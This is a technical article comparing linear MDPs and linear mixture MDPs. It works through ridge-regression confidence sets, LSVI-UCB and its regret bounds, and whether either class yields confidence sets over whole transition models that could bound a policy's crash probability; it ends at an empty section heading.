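# Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs: which one yields a confidence set over whole transition models

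## Two ways to describe an unknown transition kernel with few parameters

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a random environment. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition kernel P, where P(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. In the episodic version, each run lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy when the agent does not know P and must learn from the transitions it observes.

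The value function V of a policy gives the expected future reward from each state. The mean of V at the next state is [PV](s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s'). The value of taking action a in state s is then r(s,a) + [PV](s,a), where r is the reward and V is the value from the next step on. Computing this sum is called a Bellman backup, and repeating it from the last step to the first gives the policy's value in every state at every step. These backups depend on the kernel P only through the means [PV].

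A safety property fits the same scheme. If the reward is 1 on first entry to a bad state and 0 otherwise, the value function is the probability of reaching that state. Suppose there are three possible next states, N (normal operation), G (goal) and C (crash), and the true row of the kernel for one state-action pair is (0.84, 0.112, 0.048). With V = (0, 0, 1), the backup gives a crash probability of 0.048 within one step. If the same row applies whenever the system lands in N, and the system stops in G and C, the crash probability within two steps is 0.048 + 0.84 × 0.048, or about 0.088.

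Suppose a verifier has to decide whether an AI system's policy keeps the crash probability below some limit, using only a world model learned from data. Under a single estimated kernel, the policy may look safe when it is not, especially in states with little data. If the verifier instead has a set of kernels that contains the true one with 95% probability, it can compute the worst crash probability over the set, which bounds the real one with at least the same probability. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) builds such a set from the models consistent with the data so far. Its algorithm plans with the most favourable model in the set to encourage exploration, whereas a verifier would look for the least favourable one.

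### Where the unknown part sits

With many states nobody can learn every entry of P separately, so theorists assume that a small number d of features describes it. In a linear MDP the kernel has the form

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) μᵢ(s'),

where the learner knows the d-dimensional feature vector φ(s,a) of every state-action pair and does not know the d measures μ₁, …, μ_d over next states. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, let the measures be signed, so that they may assign negative weight to some states, and let them differ from step to step. They require ‖φ(s,a)‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖μ(S)‖₂ ≤ √d, where μ(S) is the vector of the d total masses, and they assume that the reward is linear in φ as well.

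The norm conditions bound the coefficients that a regression has to find. In the course slides *Linear MDPs*, Brantley and Kakade use a slightly different condition. For every function f on the states, they require the vector Σ f(s')μ(s') to have length at most √d times the largest absolute value of f. The difference matters for signed measures, because a measure with large positive and negative parts can have total mass zero. A bound on total mass then does not limit the coefficients, but the condition in the slides does.

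A linear mixture MDP has the form

P(s'|s,a) = Σᵢ θᵢ Pᵢ(s'|s,a),

where the learner knows the d base models Pᵢ and does not know the d weights θ. For a function V, let φ_V(s,a) be the vector whose i-th entry is [PᵢV](s,a), the mean of V that base model i predicts. In the definition that Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, use, ‖θ‖₂ ≤ B for some constant B, and ‖φ_V(s,a)‖₂ ≤ 1 for every V with values in [0, 1]. Taken literally, the second condition excludes a mixture of two or more ordinary probability models, since V = 1 gives a vector of d ones, of length √d. The remedy is to divide the base models by √d and multiply the weights by √d. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, avoid the rescaling by asking only that the absolute values in each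 base row sum to at most one.

Both classes go back to 2019 or earlier. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019) studies kernels that are linear in known state-action features and shows how to find a near-optimal policy with a number of samples that grows with the number of features, not the number of states. Jin and colleagues, who credit the linearity assumption to older work, gave the first algorithm for this setting that explores without a simulator and runs in polynomial time with polynomially many samples. For mixtures, *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows how to learn a combination of given, possibly inaccurate simulators. In 2020, Zeyu Jia and colleagues gave the linear mixture model its present form, and Ayoub and colleagues extended the analysis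 to general families of models.

Both models can describe the true row (0.84, 0.112, 0.048), which equals 0.8 P₁ + 0.2 P₂ with P₁ = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and P₂ = (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). In a linear MDP, the learner knows the weights (0.8, 0.2), which are the features of this state-action pair, but not the two rows. In a linear mixture MDP, the learner knows the two rows, say from an optimistic and a pessimistic simulator, but not the weights.

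The two readings differ at a second state-action pair. In a linear MDP, the unknown rows are the same for every pair and only the known weights change, so a pair with features (0.5, 0.5) has the row (0.75, 0.145, 0.105). A linear mixture MDP instead applies fixed unknown weights to known rows that vary by pair. If the simulators predict (0.70, 0.30, 0.00) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) at the second pair, its true row is (0.66, 0.26, 0.08).

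Suppose the learner has visited the first pair often enough to know its crash probability, 0.048, exactly. In the mixture, where the weights sum to one, the equation 0.01θ₁ + 0.20θ₂ = 0.048 has only the solution (0.8, 0.2). This determines every row of the kernel, including rows for pairs the learner has never visited. In the linear MDP, the equation is 0.8μ₁(C) + 0.2μ₂(C) = 0.048. The true values 0.01 and 0.20 solve it, but so do 0.06 and 0. At a pair with features (0, 1), the first solution implies a crash probability of 20% and the second a crash probability of zero. Only visits to a pair with different features can distinguish the two solutions, and doing so determines μ₁ and μ₂ only at C.

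### Counting what is unknown

A linear MDP with d features has d unknown measures, which amount to d × |S| numbers at each step (slightly fewer because probabilities must sum to one), whereas a linear mixture has only d unknown numbers. In the example, that is six against two. With a million next states it is two million against two, and with a continuous state space the linear MDP's count is infinite. Jin and colleagues note that their kernel, though linear, can still have infinitely many degrees of freedom. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, call linear MDPs non-parametric for this reason and note that data do not in general identify the full set of parameters. They write that learning the model "seems like a dead end" here, but they construct a compact approximation of the transitions that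 is accurate enough for certain backups.

The comparison unfairly favors the mixture unless it also counts what the learner must know beforehand. Features φ(s,a) amount to d numbers for each state-action pair. Base models, which must also be supplied, amount to d numbers for each triple of state, action and next state, which is |S| times as much. For Modi and colleagues, the base models are simulators, and the mixing weights vary with known features of the state and action, so one simulator can count for more in one region than in another. This is still a linear mixture, with one unknown weight for each combination of simulator and feature. Ayoub and colleagues give the example of a queueing network with unknown arrival and processing rates, whose transition matrix over a short time interval is nearly linear in those rates.

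The tabular MDP, with finitely many states and actions and no assumed structure, shows the bookkeeping most clearly. As a linear MDP it needs dimension d = |S||A|: each state-action pair gets its own coordinate, φ(s,a) has a one there and zeros elsewhere, and the unknown measure for that coordinate is the whole row P(·|s,a). As a linear mixture it needs d = |S|²|A|, since each triple (s,a,s') gets its own coordinate and the weight on it is the single number P(s'|s,a). Zhang and Sinclair spell out this construction. With three states and two actions the dimensions are 6 and 18. Yet the number of unknowns is 18 both times, since each of the six measures has three entries. The dimension d therefore does not measure the same thing in the two classes, and a bound that scales with d in one is not directly comparable with a bound that scales with d in the other. (The "base models" in this construction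 are not probability distributions, which the definition permits and which causes trouble later.)

Neither class contains the other at a fixed dimension. The kernel of a d-dimensional linear MDP, written as a matrix with one row per state-action pair and one column per next state, has rank at most d. If the state never changes, whatever the agent does, the kernel has rank |S|, so a linear MDP needs at least |S| features to represent it. A linear mixture MDP can use that kernel as its only base model. Conversely, suppose the next state is drawn from one unknown distribution μ regardless of the current state and action. This is a linear MDP with the single feature φ = 1, but a mixture needs |S| known base models to cover every possible μ.

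*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020), which calls linear mixture MDPs "linear kernel MDPs", gives a continuous example of one that is not a linear MDP. Under base model i, the next state is normally distributed around s + i with standard deviation |a|, and no such density splits into a factor in (s,a) times a factor in s'. The paper also gives a linear MDP that is not a linear mixture MDP, with unknown measures and positive features that sum to one. This second example depends on the measures being unknown, since any single kernel is trivially a mixture for a learner who already has it as a base model. The family of kernels that remain possible for the learner does not fit the mixture form.

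Modi and colleagues describe the linear MDP as a special case of their mixtures, in which each base model is a single distribution that does not depend on state or action. This is correct for the form of the kernel, but their learner knows the base distributions, and they acknowledge that some linear MDP algorithms do not need this knowledge. They add that if the base models in their own setting were unknown, learning would take a number of samples at least proportional to |S||A|, because even one unknown base model that can depend on s and a in any way is an arbitrary MDP. Linear MDPs avoid this problem because their unknown measures are the same for every state-action pair. A bilinear MDP, in which the learner also knows features of the next state and lacks only a finite matrix connecting the two sets of features, belongs to both classes.

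### Guarantees about values and guarantees about models

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It equals half their ℓ1 distance, ½Σ|p(s') − q(s')|. The entries of P₁ and P₂ differ by 0.30, 0.11 and 0.19, so their distance is 0.30. If the weights sum to one, an error of 0.05 in θ₂ therefore changes the mixed row by 0.015 in total variation and its crash probability by 0.0095.

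Total variation distance is also the largest possible difference between the means of V under p and q, over all V with values in [0, 1]. The V that equals 1 where p exceeds q and 0 elsewhere attains this maximum. So an error bound on [PV] that holds for all such V is a total variation bound, while a bound for only one V constrains the row only weakly. For example, the estimated row (0.452, 0.5, 0.048) has no error for the crash indicator V = (0, 0, 1), but its total variation distance from the true row is 0.388. A verifier who used it to estimate the probability of moving to the goal would get 50% instead of the true 11.2%.

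A value-level guarantee bounds the error of the predicted mean [PV](s,a) for functions V in a stated class. Its strength depends on that class, which may be a single function, the functions that a particular planning algorithm can produce, or all bounded functions. Brantley and Kakade describe the narrow version, writing that in their linear MDP algorithm "we never estimate" the kernel, only the mean of the specific function that the planner needs at that moment.

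A model-level confidence set is a set of whole transition kernels, computed from the data, that contains the true kernel with a stated probability, such as 95%. If it contains the true kernel, the worst case over the set is a valid bound for every policy and every property, including properties chosen after data collection. The set of all kernels also meets this definition, so a useful set must also be small in the respects that affect these bounds.

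### Ridge regression, the Gram matrix and the ellipsoid

Most estimators for either class rest on one statistical tool. The learner observes pairs (xₜ, yₜ) with yₜ = xₜ·w + ηₜ, where xₜ is a known vector, w an unknown coefficient vector and ηₜ noise with mean zero. Ridge regression picks the ŵ that minimises Σ(yₜ − xₜ·w)² + λ‖w‖₂², where the penalty λ > 0 keeps the solution unique when the data are few. The solution is ŵ = Λ⁻¹Σxₜyₜ with

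Λ = λI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ.

This Λ is the Gram matrix, which records the directions the data have covered. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) as roughly the number of samples the learner has in the direction x. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has visited a pair with features (0.8, 0.2) a hundred times. The formula gives about 101 effective samples in the direction (0.8, 0.2) and about one in the direction (0, 1), and that one comes almost entirely from the penalty.

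How far can ŵ be from w? Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved the bound that most of this literature uses. Assume that ‖w‖₂ ≤ S₀ and that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which holds for instance when it has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2R. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times t simultaneously,

(w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ β², where β = R√(2 log(det(Λ)^½ / (δ det(λI)^½))) + √λ S₀.

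If every xₜ has length at most L, the first term of β is at most R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)), so the radius grows like √d and only very slowly with t. The inequality confines w to an ellipsoid around ŵ that is narrow in the directions the data have covered and wide in the others. The prediction x·ŵ is therefore within β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) of the truth for every x simultaneously. Statisticians call the bound self-normalised because the same data produce both the error and the matrix that measures it. The bound allows the learner to choose each xₜ based on everything seen before, as any exploring agent does. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that several earlier authors got this dependence on past data wrong.

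We can treat the example as a linear MDP, with yₜ = 1 if the next state is C and 0 otherwise, and set R = ½, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and S₀ = √2. After 100 visits to the pair with features (0.8, 0.2), β is about 3.0 and the interval for the pair's crash probability is ±0.30, which is too wide to be useful when the true value is 0.048. After 10,000 visits, the interval is ±0.033. For a pair with features (0, 1), the interval after the same 10,000 visits is still wider than ±3, so it gives no information about the probability.

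Crashes are rare, so their variance is small. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on minimax-optimal learning, prove a bound that exploits small variance by replacing the leading term R√d with σ√d + R, where σ² bounds the variance of the noise and R bounds its size. This improves the rate, but with the constants they state, the radius in this example after 10,000 visits is above 120 instead of about 3.3, so a verifier with two features and a moderate data set should keep the older inequality.

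The two classes use the regression differently in one respect, which the table shows for the state-action pair whose true row is (0.84, 0.112, 0.048).

| | Linear MDP | Linear mixture MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Known regressor x, target "crash" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.01, 0.20) |
| Unknown coefficient w, target "crash" | (0.01, 0.20) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Known regressor x, target "goal" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.09, 0.20) |
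| Unknown coefficient w, target "goal" | (0.09, 0.20) | (0.8, 0.2) |

In a linear MDP, the coefficient is the vector Σ V(s')μ(s'), which changes with the target V. Each new target therefore needs its own regression, and the ellipsoid around the solution applies only to that V. In a linear mixture MDP, the coefficient is θ for every target, so the learner can pool observations with different targets in one regression. Each θ in the resulting ellipsoid determines a full kernel through the base models, so the ellipsoid defines a set of kernels.

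The mixture's confidence set can still be too large to use. If every target in the data was the crash indicator at this one pair, the regressor was always (0.01, 0.20), and the ellipsoid stays as wide in the perpendicular direction as it was before any data, unless the learner also uses the fact that the weights sum to one. In a linear MDP, a learner who covers all the feature directions and knows enough about the possible next states may be able to control many targets together. In both classes, whether a value-level guarantee yields a model-level confidence set tight enough to check a property depends on the data and the prior knowledge.

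## What least-squares value iteration learns in a linear MDP

The standard algorithm for linear MDPs, which Jin and colleagues call LSVI-UCB, plans without constructing a transition kernel. It adds an upper confidence bound to least-squares value iteration, an older method that fits value functions by regression. Before each episode, it fits one value function for each step of the episode, and its confidence guarantee applies to those fits.

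### One regression per step

Before episode k, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, H, to the first. When it reaches step h it already has an estimated value function V for step h + 1 (after the last step, V is zero). It then does four things:

1. It goes through the transitions at step h in all earlier episodes. For each one it records the features φ(s,a) and the target r(s,a) + V(s'), where s' is the state that followed.
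2. It runs a ridge regression of the targets on the features, which gives a weight vector w.
3. It sets Q(s,a) = min{w·φ(s,a) + β‖φ(s,a)‖, H}, where ‖φ‖ stands for √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) and Λ is the Gram matrix for step h. The term with β is a bonus for pairs whose features the data cover poorly. The cap at H does no harm, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy can earn more than H.
4. It sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a) over the actions and moves back to step h − 1.

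The agent then plays the episode, always taking the action with the largest Q, and the H new transitions join the data.

Linear regression suits the second step because φ(s,a) does not depend on s' and so factors out of the sum over next states. For any V, this gives [PV](s,a) = φ(s,a)·w_V, with the coefficient vector w_V = Σ V(s')μ(s') as before. The maximum over actions, the bonus and the cap make V a complicated function of the state, but its mean at the next step is still exactly linear in φ, so the d entries of w_V describe that mean for every state-action pair.

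For the two-step crash probability in the running example, V(N) = 0.048, V(G) = 0 and V(C) = 1. The vector w_V is therefore (0.90 × 0.048 + 0.01, 0.60 × 0.048 + 0.20) = (0.0532, 0.2288), and the pair with features (0.8, 0.2) has a two-step crash probability of 0.088, as before. A learner who has estimated the two entries of w_V can predict this probability for any features, but cannot recover the two rows used to compute them.

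The algorithm requires a reward that is linear in φ. A reward for entering the crash state C meets this requirement because the probability of entering C next is φ(s,a)·μ(C).

### Value functions that depend on the data

The self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies to regression whose noise has mean zero given the past. The noise V(s') − [PV](s,a) has this property when the function V is chosen in advance, but not in LSVI-UCB, because the algorithm computes V from data at later steps of the same episodes, and those data include the states s' that serve as targets.

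If V depends on the data, its average in that data can be far from its true mean. For an extreme example, suppose a state-action pair leads to a million equally likely next states and the learner has visited it a thousand times. Let V equal 1 on the next states it observed and 0 everywhere else. The average of V in the data is 1, but its true mean is at most 0.001. LSVI-UCB cannot produce this V unless the features are rich enough to pick out the observed states, and the fix used by Jin and colleagues relies on this restriction.

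Every value function in the algorithm has the form

V(s) = min{ max_a [ w·φ(s,a) + b√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)) ], H }

for some vector w, some number b and some matrix Λ, all within known bounds. Call the class of all such functions 𝒱. Although it is infinite, a finite list of functions can cover it, in the sense that every V in 𝒱 lies within ε of some function on the list at every state. The functions on the list do not depend on the data, so the self-normalised bound applies to each of them. A union bound then makes it hold for the whole list together, and the remaining distance ε adds a small error.

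The price of the union bound is the logarithm of the length of the list, which is at most

d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(λε²)),

where L bounds the length of w and B bounds b. The term with d comes from the vector w, and the term with d² from the matrix in the bonus. For a single fixed function, the squared radius of the confidence ellipsoid grows like d. For the class it grows like d², so the radius itself is larger by a factor of √d.

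Put together, the lemmas give the following statement. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, for all episodes k, all steps h, all pairs (s,a) and all functions V in 𝒱 simultaneously,

|φ(s,a)·ŵ_V − [PV](s,a)| ≤ β‖φ(s,a)‖, with β = c·dH√(log(2dT/δ)).

Here ŵ_V is the ridge estimate for V from the data before episode k, T = KH is the total number of steps, and c is a constant that the paper does not specify.

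With d = 10, H = 10, λ = 1, 10,000 episodes, a failure probability δ of 5%, and c = 1 in the covering bound, the logarithm of the list's size is about 2,600, while the other terms add up to about 50. With the constants in the proof, the radius is roughly eleven times the radius for a function fixed in advance, rather than √10 (about three) times. Even if all 10,000 visits went in a single direction, the error bound in that direction would slightly exceed H, the whole range of V. For a fixed function, it would be a tenth of that range. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but its constants don't give a usable interval for a moderate data set.

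The restriction to 𝒱 also has an advantage. Jin and colleagues point out that their proof never uses linearity of the kernel as such, only that [PV] is linear in φ for the functions V in 𝒱. The algorithm would therefore work in some environments that are not linear MDPs. For a verifier this is a mixed blessing. In such an environment, the regression for a function outside 𝒱, such as the indicator of an unusual event, can be wrong however much data there are, and good performance of the agent would not reveal it. (They also show that if the states are finite, every state has two actions with different features, and Bellman backups map linear functions to linear functions for every policy, then the kernel has to be linear.)

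The analysis also covers kernels that are only approximately linear, within total variation distance ζ of a linear form. The radius then gains a term of order ζ√(kd)H in episode k. Since ‖φ(s,a)‖ shrinks no faster than 1/√k, the interval never gets narrower than about ζ√d H. The bound also contains a further error of 4Hζ that more data does not reduce. With ζ = 0.01, d = 10 and H = 10, these two quantities are about 0.3 and 0.4, where V ranges from 0 to 10.

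### Regret bounds, old and new

Papers in this field mostly measure success by regret, the total over K episodes of the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. The confidence statement implies, by induction from the last step to the first, that adding the bonus keeps Q from falling below the value of the best policy. The agent's shortfall in an episode is then at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along its path, plus noise. Each visit in a poorly covered direction increases the Gram matrix there, which shrinks later bonuses in that direction, and over K episodes the bonuses add up to about βH√(dK). With β of order dH, the regret of LSVI-UCB is of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states. Jin and colleagues write the same bound as √(d³H³T), where T = HK is the total number of steps.

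*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) improved this to order d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. For large K, this matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound that Zhou and colleagues proved in their work on linear mixtures. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its estimated variance saves a factor of √H. The other saving, a factor of √d, is more interesting here because it comes from avoiding most of the covering argument.

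The estimated value function V can be written as the optimal value function V* plus the difference V − V*. The learner does not know V*, but V* is a fixed function that does not depend on the data, so bounding its noise requires no covering argument. The difference depends on the data, so bounding its noise still requires one. As the estimates improve, the difference shrinks, and its noise becomes small even after multiplication by the covering factor.

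The algorithm needs variance estimates that stay valid in later episodes. It therefore keeps its optimistic value functions from increasing between episodes by taking the minimum of each fresh estimate and the previous value function. It also maintains a pessimistic value function, and the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic functions bounds the unknown V − V*. A minimum over K past estimates would belong to a much larger function class, whose covering number grows with K, so the algorithm refits only when the determinant of some step's Gram matrix has doubled. This happens at most about dH log K times.

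This bound is better than the one for LSVI-UCB only for very long runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the term d√(H³K) exceeds d⁷H⁸ once K is above d¹²H¹³. With d = H = 10 that is 10²⁵ episodes, and until about 10²³ episodes the LSVI-UCB bound is smaller. The sharper radius also holds only for the value functions that this algorithm computes for this reward, because they approach V*, and not for every function in the class. A verifier interested in another property would have to run the procedure again with another reward.

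Hu and colleagues (2022) had claimed the same rate earlier in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their construction of an extra, over-optimistic value function contained an error. They later repaired the proof with the rarely updated value functions of He and colleagues and acknowledged the correction. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to general function classes and recovers the near-optimal rate for linear MDPs. It lists the bounds for LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++ with one factor of H fewer, which is consistent with scaling the total reward to at most one.

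*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies how regret depends on the gap between the best action and the others, and makes two small changes to LSVI-UCB++. The first corrects a slip in the published pseudocode, which resets the reference episode inside the loop over steps, as soon as a determinant has doubled. Read literally, the pseudocode would refresh the value function at step H and leave all earlier steps unchanged. The second change relaxes how the algorithm normalises its variance estimates. The near-optimal rate still holds with both changes.

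### The model inside the regression

So far the algorithm looks like a method for estimating values only, and Jin and colleagues remark that one can view it as "model-free". Their own analysis contains a model all the same. Leave out the reward and write the prediction for a function V in full:

φ(s,a)·ŵ_V = Σ_τ cτ(s,a) V(s'τ), where cτ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(sτ,aτ).

The sum runs over past transitions τ, and the coefficients cτ depend on the features but not on V. The regressions for all functions V therefore amount to taking means under a single estimated kernel P̂, which puts weight cτ(s,a) on the next state observed in transition τ and zero weight on states that never occurred. Least-squares value iteration is ordinary value iteration in this implicit model, with a bonus added at each backup.

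In the tabular case, P̂(s'|s,a) is the number of observed moves from (s,a) to s' divided by the number of visits to (s,a) plus λ, which shrinks the usual frequency slightly. With general features, P̂ also uses transitions from other pairs. Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has visited two pairs a hundred times each. The first has features (0.8, 0.2), with 84 moves to N, 11 to G and 5 to C. The second has features (0.5, 0.5), with 75, 14 and 11. For an unvisited pair with features (0.65, 0.35), each transition from the first pair gets weight 0.00500 and each one from the second gets 0.00491. The implicit row is (0.788, 0.124, 0.079), against a true row of (0.795, 0.1285, 0.0765). Regressing the crash indicator on the features would give the same 0.079.

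The entries of the implicit row sum to 0.990 because the ridge penalty shrinks the estimate towards zero. Some weights are negative for features outside the range of the data, so P̂ need not be a valid kernel.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) built on the model-based reading in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*. They study learning when an adversary has tampered with the rewards and transitions of some episodes. Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel, each with a different tolerance for corruption, and lets the more tolerant ones rule out actions for the others. It handles both tabular and linear MDPs, changing only how it computes the estimated model and the bonuses. They added the linear case in 2020 and note that other researchers unified the two cases in a similar way at the same time.

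LSVI-UCB can therefore be called either model-free or model-based. The data determine an explicit estimate P̂ of the transition kernel P, but the analysis does not prove that P̂ is close to P as a distribution. With a million equally likely next states and a thousand visits, P̂ puts almost all its weight on at most a thousand states, so its total variation distance from P is nearly 1. P̂ still estimates the mean of a function fixed in advance about as accurately as a thousand samples allow.

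### Bonuses as sets of models

In concurrent work, *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) compares and unifies two ways of making an agent optimistic. A model-optimistic algorithm, such as that of Ayoub and colleagues, plans with the most favourable kernel in a set of plausible ones. A value-optimistic algorithm, such as LSVI-UCB, uses one estimated kernel and adds a bonus to each backup. Using a set of kernels simplifies the probabilistic arguments, but bonuses are much easier to compute with.

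For tabular MDPs, they prove that every model-optimistic algorithm of a broad type has an equivalent value-optimistic form. Let the plausible rows at (s,a) be all distributions p with D(p, P̂(·|s,a)) ≤ ε(s,a), where D measures distance. Finding the best policy and kernel means optimising over kernels P̃ and occupancy measures q, where q(s,a) is the probability that the policy visits (s,a) at a given step. The expected reward Σ q(s,a)r(s,a) is linear in q, but the problem is non-convex because q and P̃ are multiplied together in the constraint that the probabilities at one step must produce those at the next.

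The remedy is a change of variables. Let J(s,a,s') = q(s,a)P̃(s'|s,a), the probability of visiting the pair and then moving to s'. If D is convex and scales in proportion to its arguments, as norms do, all constraints are convex in q and J. Lagrangian duality then turns the problem into a backward recursion:

V_h(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + [P̂V_{h+1}](s,a) + bonus(s,a) },

where bonus(s,a) is the maximum of Σ (p(s') − P̂(s'|s,a))V_{h+1}(s') over the plausible rows p. In words, the bonus is the most by which any plausible row can raise the predicted mean.

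Suppose the estimated row is (0.84, 0.112, 0.048), D is total variation distance, and the limit is 0.05. The highest crash probability of any row in the set is then 0.098, which is the estimate of 0.048 plus the crash indicator's bonus of 0.05. Searching over the set therefore gives the same answer as adding the bonus. This also holds over many steps because the constraints are separate for each state-action pair and step, so the recursion can choose the worst (or best) row at each one independently.

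In linear MDPs total variation is the wrong distance, for the reason given above. A set wide enough to contain the true kernel would have to grow with the square root of the number of states, and Neu and Pike-Burke note that it could become trivially large. They define the distance through the value functions instead:

D(p, P̂(·|s,a)) = the supremum, over g in 𝒱, of Σ (p(s') − P̂(s'|s,a)) g(s').

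Here 𝒱 is the class of functions that the optimistic recursion can produce. The analysis uses features of the state alone and a separate unknown matrix for each action, which is a special case of the linear MDP. If ε(s,a) equals C‖φ‖ with C of order dH, the true kernel satisfies the constraint at every pair in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Since V_{h+1} belongs to 𝒱, no plausible row can raise the mean of V_{h+1} by more than ε(s,a), so the algorithm can use ε(s,a) as the bonus. This gives LSVI-UCB, with the regret bound of Jin and colleagues.

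There is thus a set of whole kernels behind LSVI-UCB: those that predict every V in the class nearly as the estimate does. It contains the true kernel with high probability, so it meets the definition of a model-level confidence set. (As written, the distance only limits how far a model's mean may exceed the estimated one, which is all that optimism needs. A verifier who needs both directions can take the absolute value, since the covering argument bounds the error on both sides.)

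Neu and Pike-Burke also consider a single constraint on the whole matrix of unknown measures instead of one constraint per pair. The bonus is then linear in the features, so the value functions no longer contain the square-root term with its d² parameters, and the regret falls to order d√(H³T). However, the algorithm has to maximise a convex function over a convex set, which is intractable in general. The algorithm is essentially the same as an earlier method called Eleanor. In 2020 they listed finding an efficient algorithm with regret of order Hd√T as an open problem. The bound of He and colleagues, rewritten in terms of T, has this form for large K.

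### Where the models in the set disagree

The set constrains a transition model only through the means of functions in 𝒱. Each of these functions depends on the state s only through the feature vectors φ(s,a) of the actions available there. If two states have the same features for every action, every function in 𝒱 gives them the same value, so constraints on the means cannot determine how the probability is divided between the two states.

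Suppose N consists of two states that differ in whether a warning light is on, the light does not affect the features, and the true row gives 0.80 to "light off" and 0.04 to "light on". A kernel that moves all 0.84 to "light on" makes the same prediction as the true kernel for every V in 𝒱. So whenever the true kernel is in the set, this one is too, even though the total variation distance between their rows is 0.80. Requiring every model in the set to be a linear MDP with the same features would not exclude this kernel, because one can shift the weight inside each unknown measure. A verifier using this set to bound the probability that the light comes on could not rule out any value from 0 to 0.84.

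The data contain much more than that. A regression with the indicator of "light on" as its target would estimate the probability at about 0.04, with an ordinary confidence interval. Summarising the data by a set about the planner's value functions discards this information.

In the tabular case, by contrast, w can give any value to any state, so 𝒱 contains every function with values between 0 and H, and the set limits the total variation distance. But β grows like d, which is |S||A| here. Most linear MDPs of interest lie between these two cases. Their features distinguish some next states and merge others, and the set is tight for the distinctions the features make.

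### One event at a time

For linear MDPs, Neu and Pike-Burke prove a bound for any function g with values in [−H, H] that the learner fixes before seeing the data. Its radius is of order H√d, without the extra √d of the covering argument. The learner can therefore estimate the probability of a single event fixed in advance, even one unrelated to her planner, wherever the data give good coverage.

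The 95% guarantee is limited because it applies to each event's interval separately. Each interval is wrong on its own 5% of data sets, and together these may include every data set, so the probability that all the intervals are right at once can be below 95%. To cover a list of m events, the learner divides δ by m, which adds only a log m term inside the square root.

The table shows the effect for the pair with features (0.65, 0.35) after 10,000 visits to each of the pairs with features (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). It uses the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

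| Events covered simultaneously | Error bound for each probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.027 |
| 8 (all events with 3 next states) | ±0.028 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 |
| 2^1,000,000 (all events with a million next states) | ±4.2 |

With three next states, bounding all events takes little more data than bounding one. A verifier with a thousand listed properties also needs little more data than one with a single property. With a million next states, a bound on all events is useless at this amount of data, and narrowing it to ±0.03 would take about 390 million visits instead of 20,000.

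Replacing the union bound with a cleverer method would not remove this dependence on the number of states. Jin and colleagues state that when the state space is infinite, no algorithm can establish closeness in total variation from finitely many samples. Suppose, for example, that the only feature always equals 1, so the next state always comes from the same unknown distribution. This distribution is uniform either over 2m states or over a randomly chosen half of them. With far fewer than √m samples, the learner will almost certainly see no state twice, and without repeats it cannot tell the two cases apart. But the two distributions are at total variation distance ½, so any estimate is at least ¼ away from one of them. With infinitely many states, m can be arbitrarily large.

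Even so, the error for each event fixed in advance shrinks at the usual rate. In this sense a linear MDP supports only value estimates. The learner can bound the probability of any event she fixes in advance, or of a long list of such events, but not of all events at once when there are many next states and she knows nothing about them except the features φ.

Fixing a property in advance is not enough when the property extends over several steps. The event "crash at the next step" is a fixed function of the next state. But for the probability of a crash within ten steps, the regression target at every step except the last is a value function that the learner has estimated from data. A covering argument can handle this dependence, but it adds a factor of √d to the bound. Using separate data for each step instead makes the value function for step h + 1 independent of the transitions at step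 h. This restores the tighter bound for a fixed function but requires up to H times as many episodes.

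## Parameter sets from value-targeted regression in a linear mixture MDP

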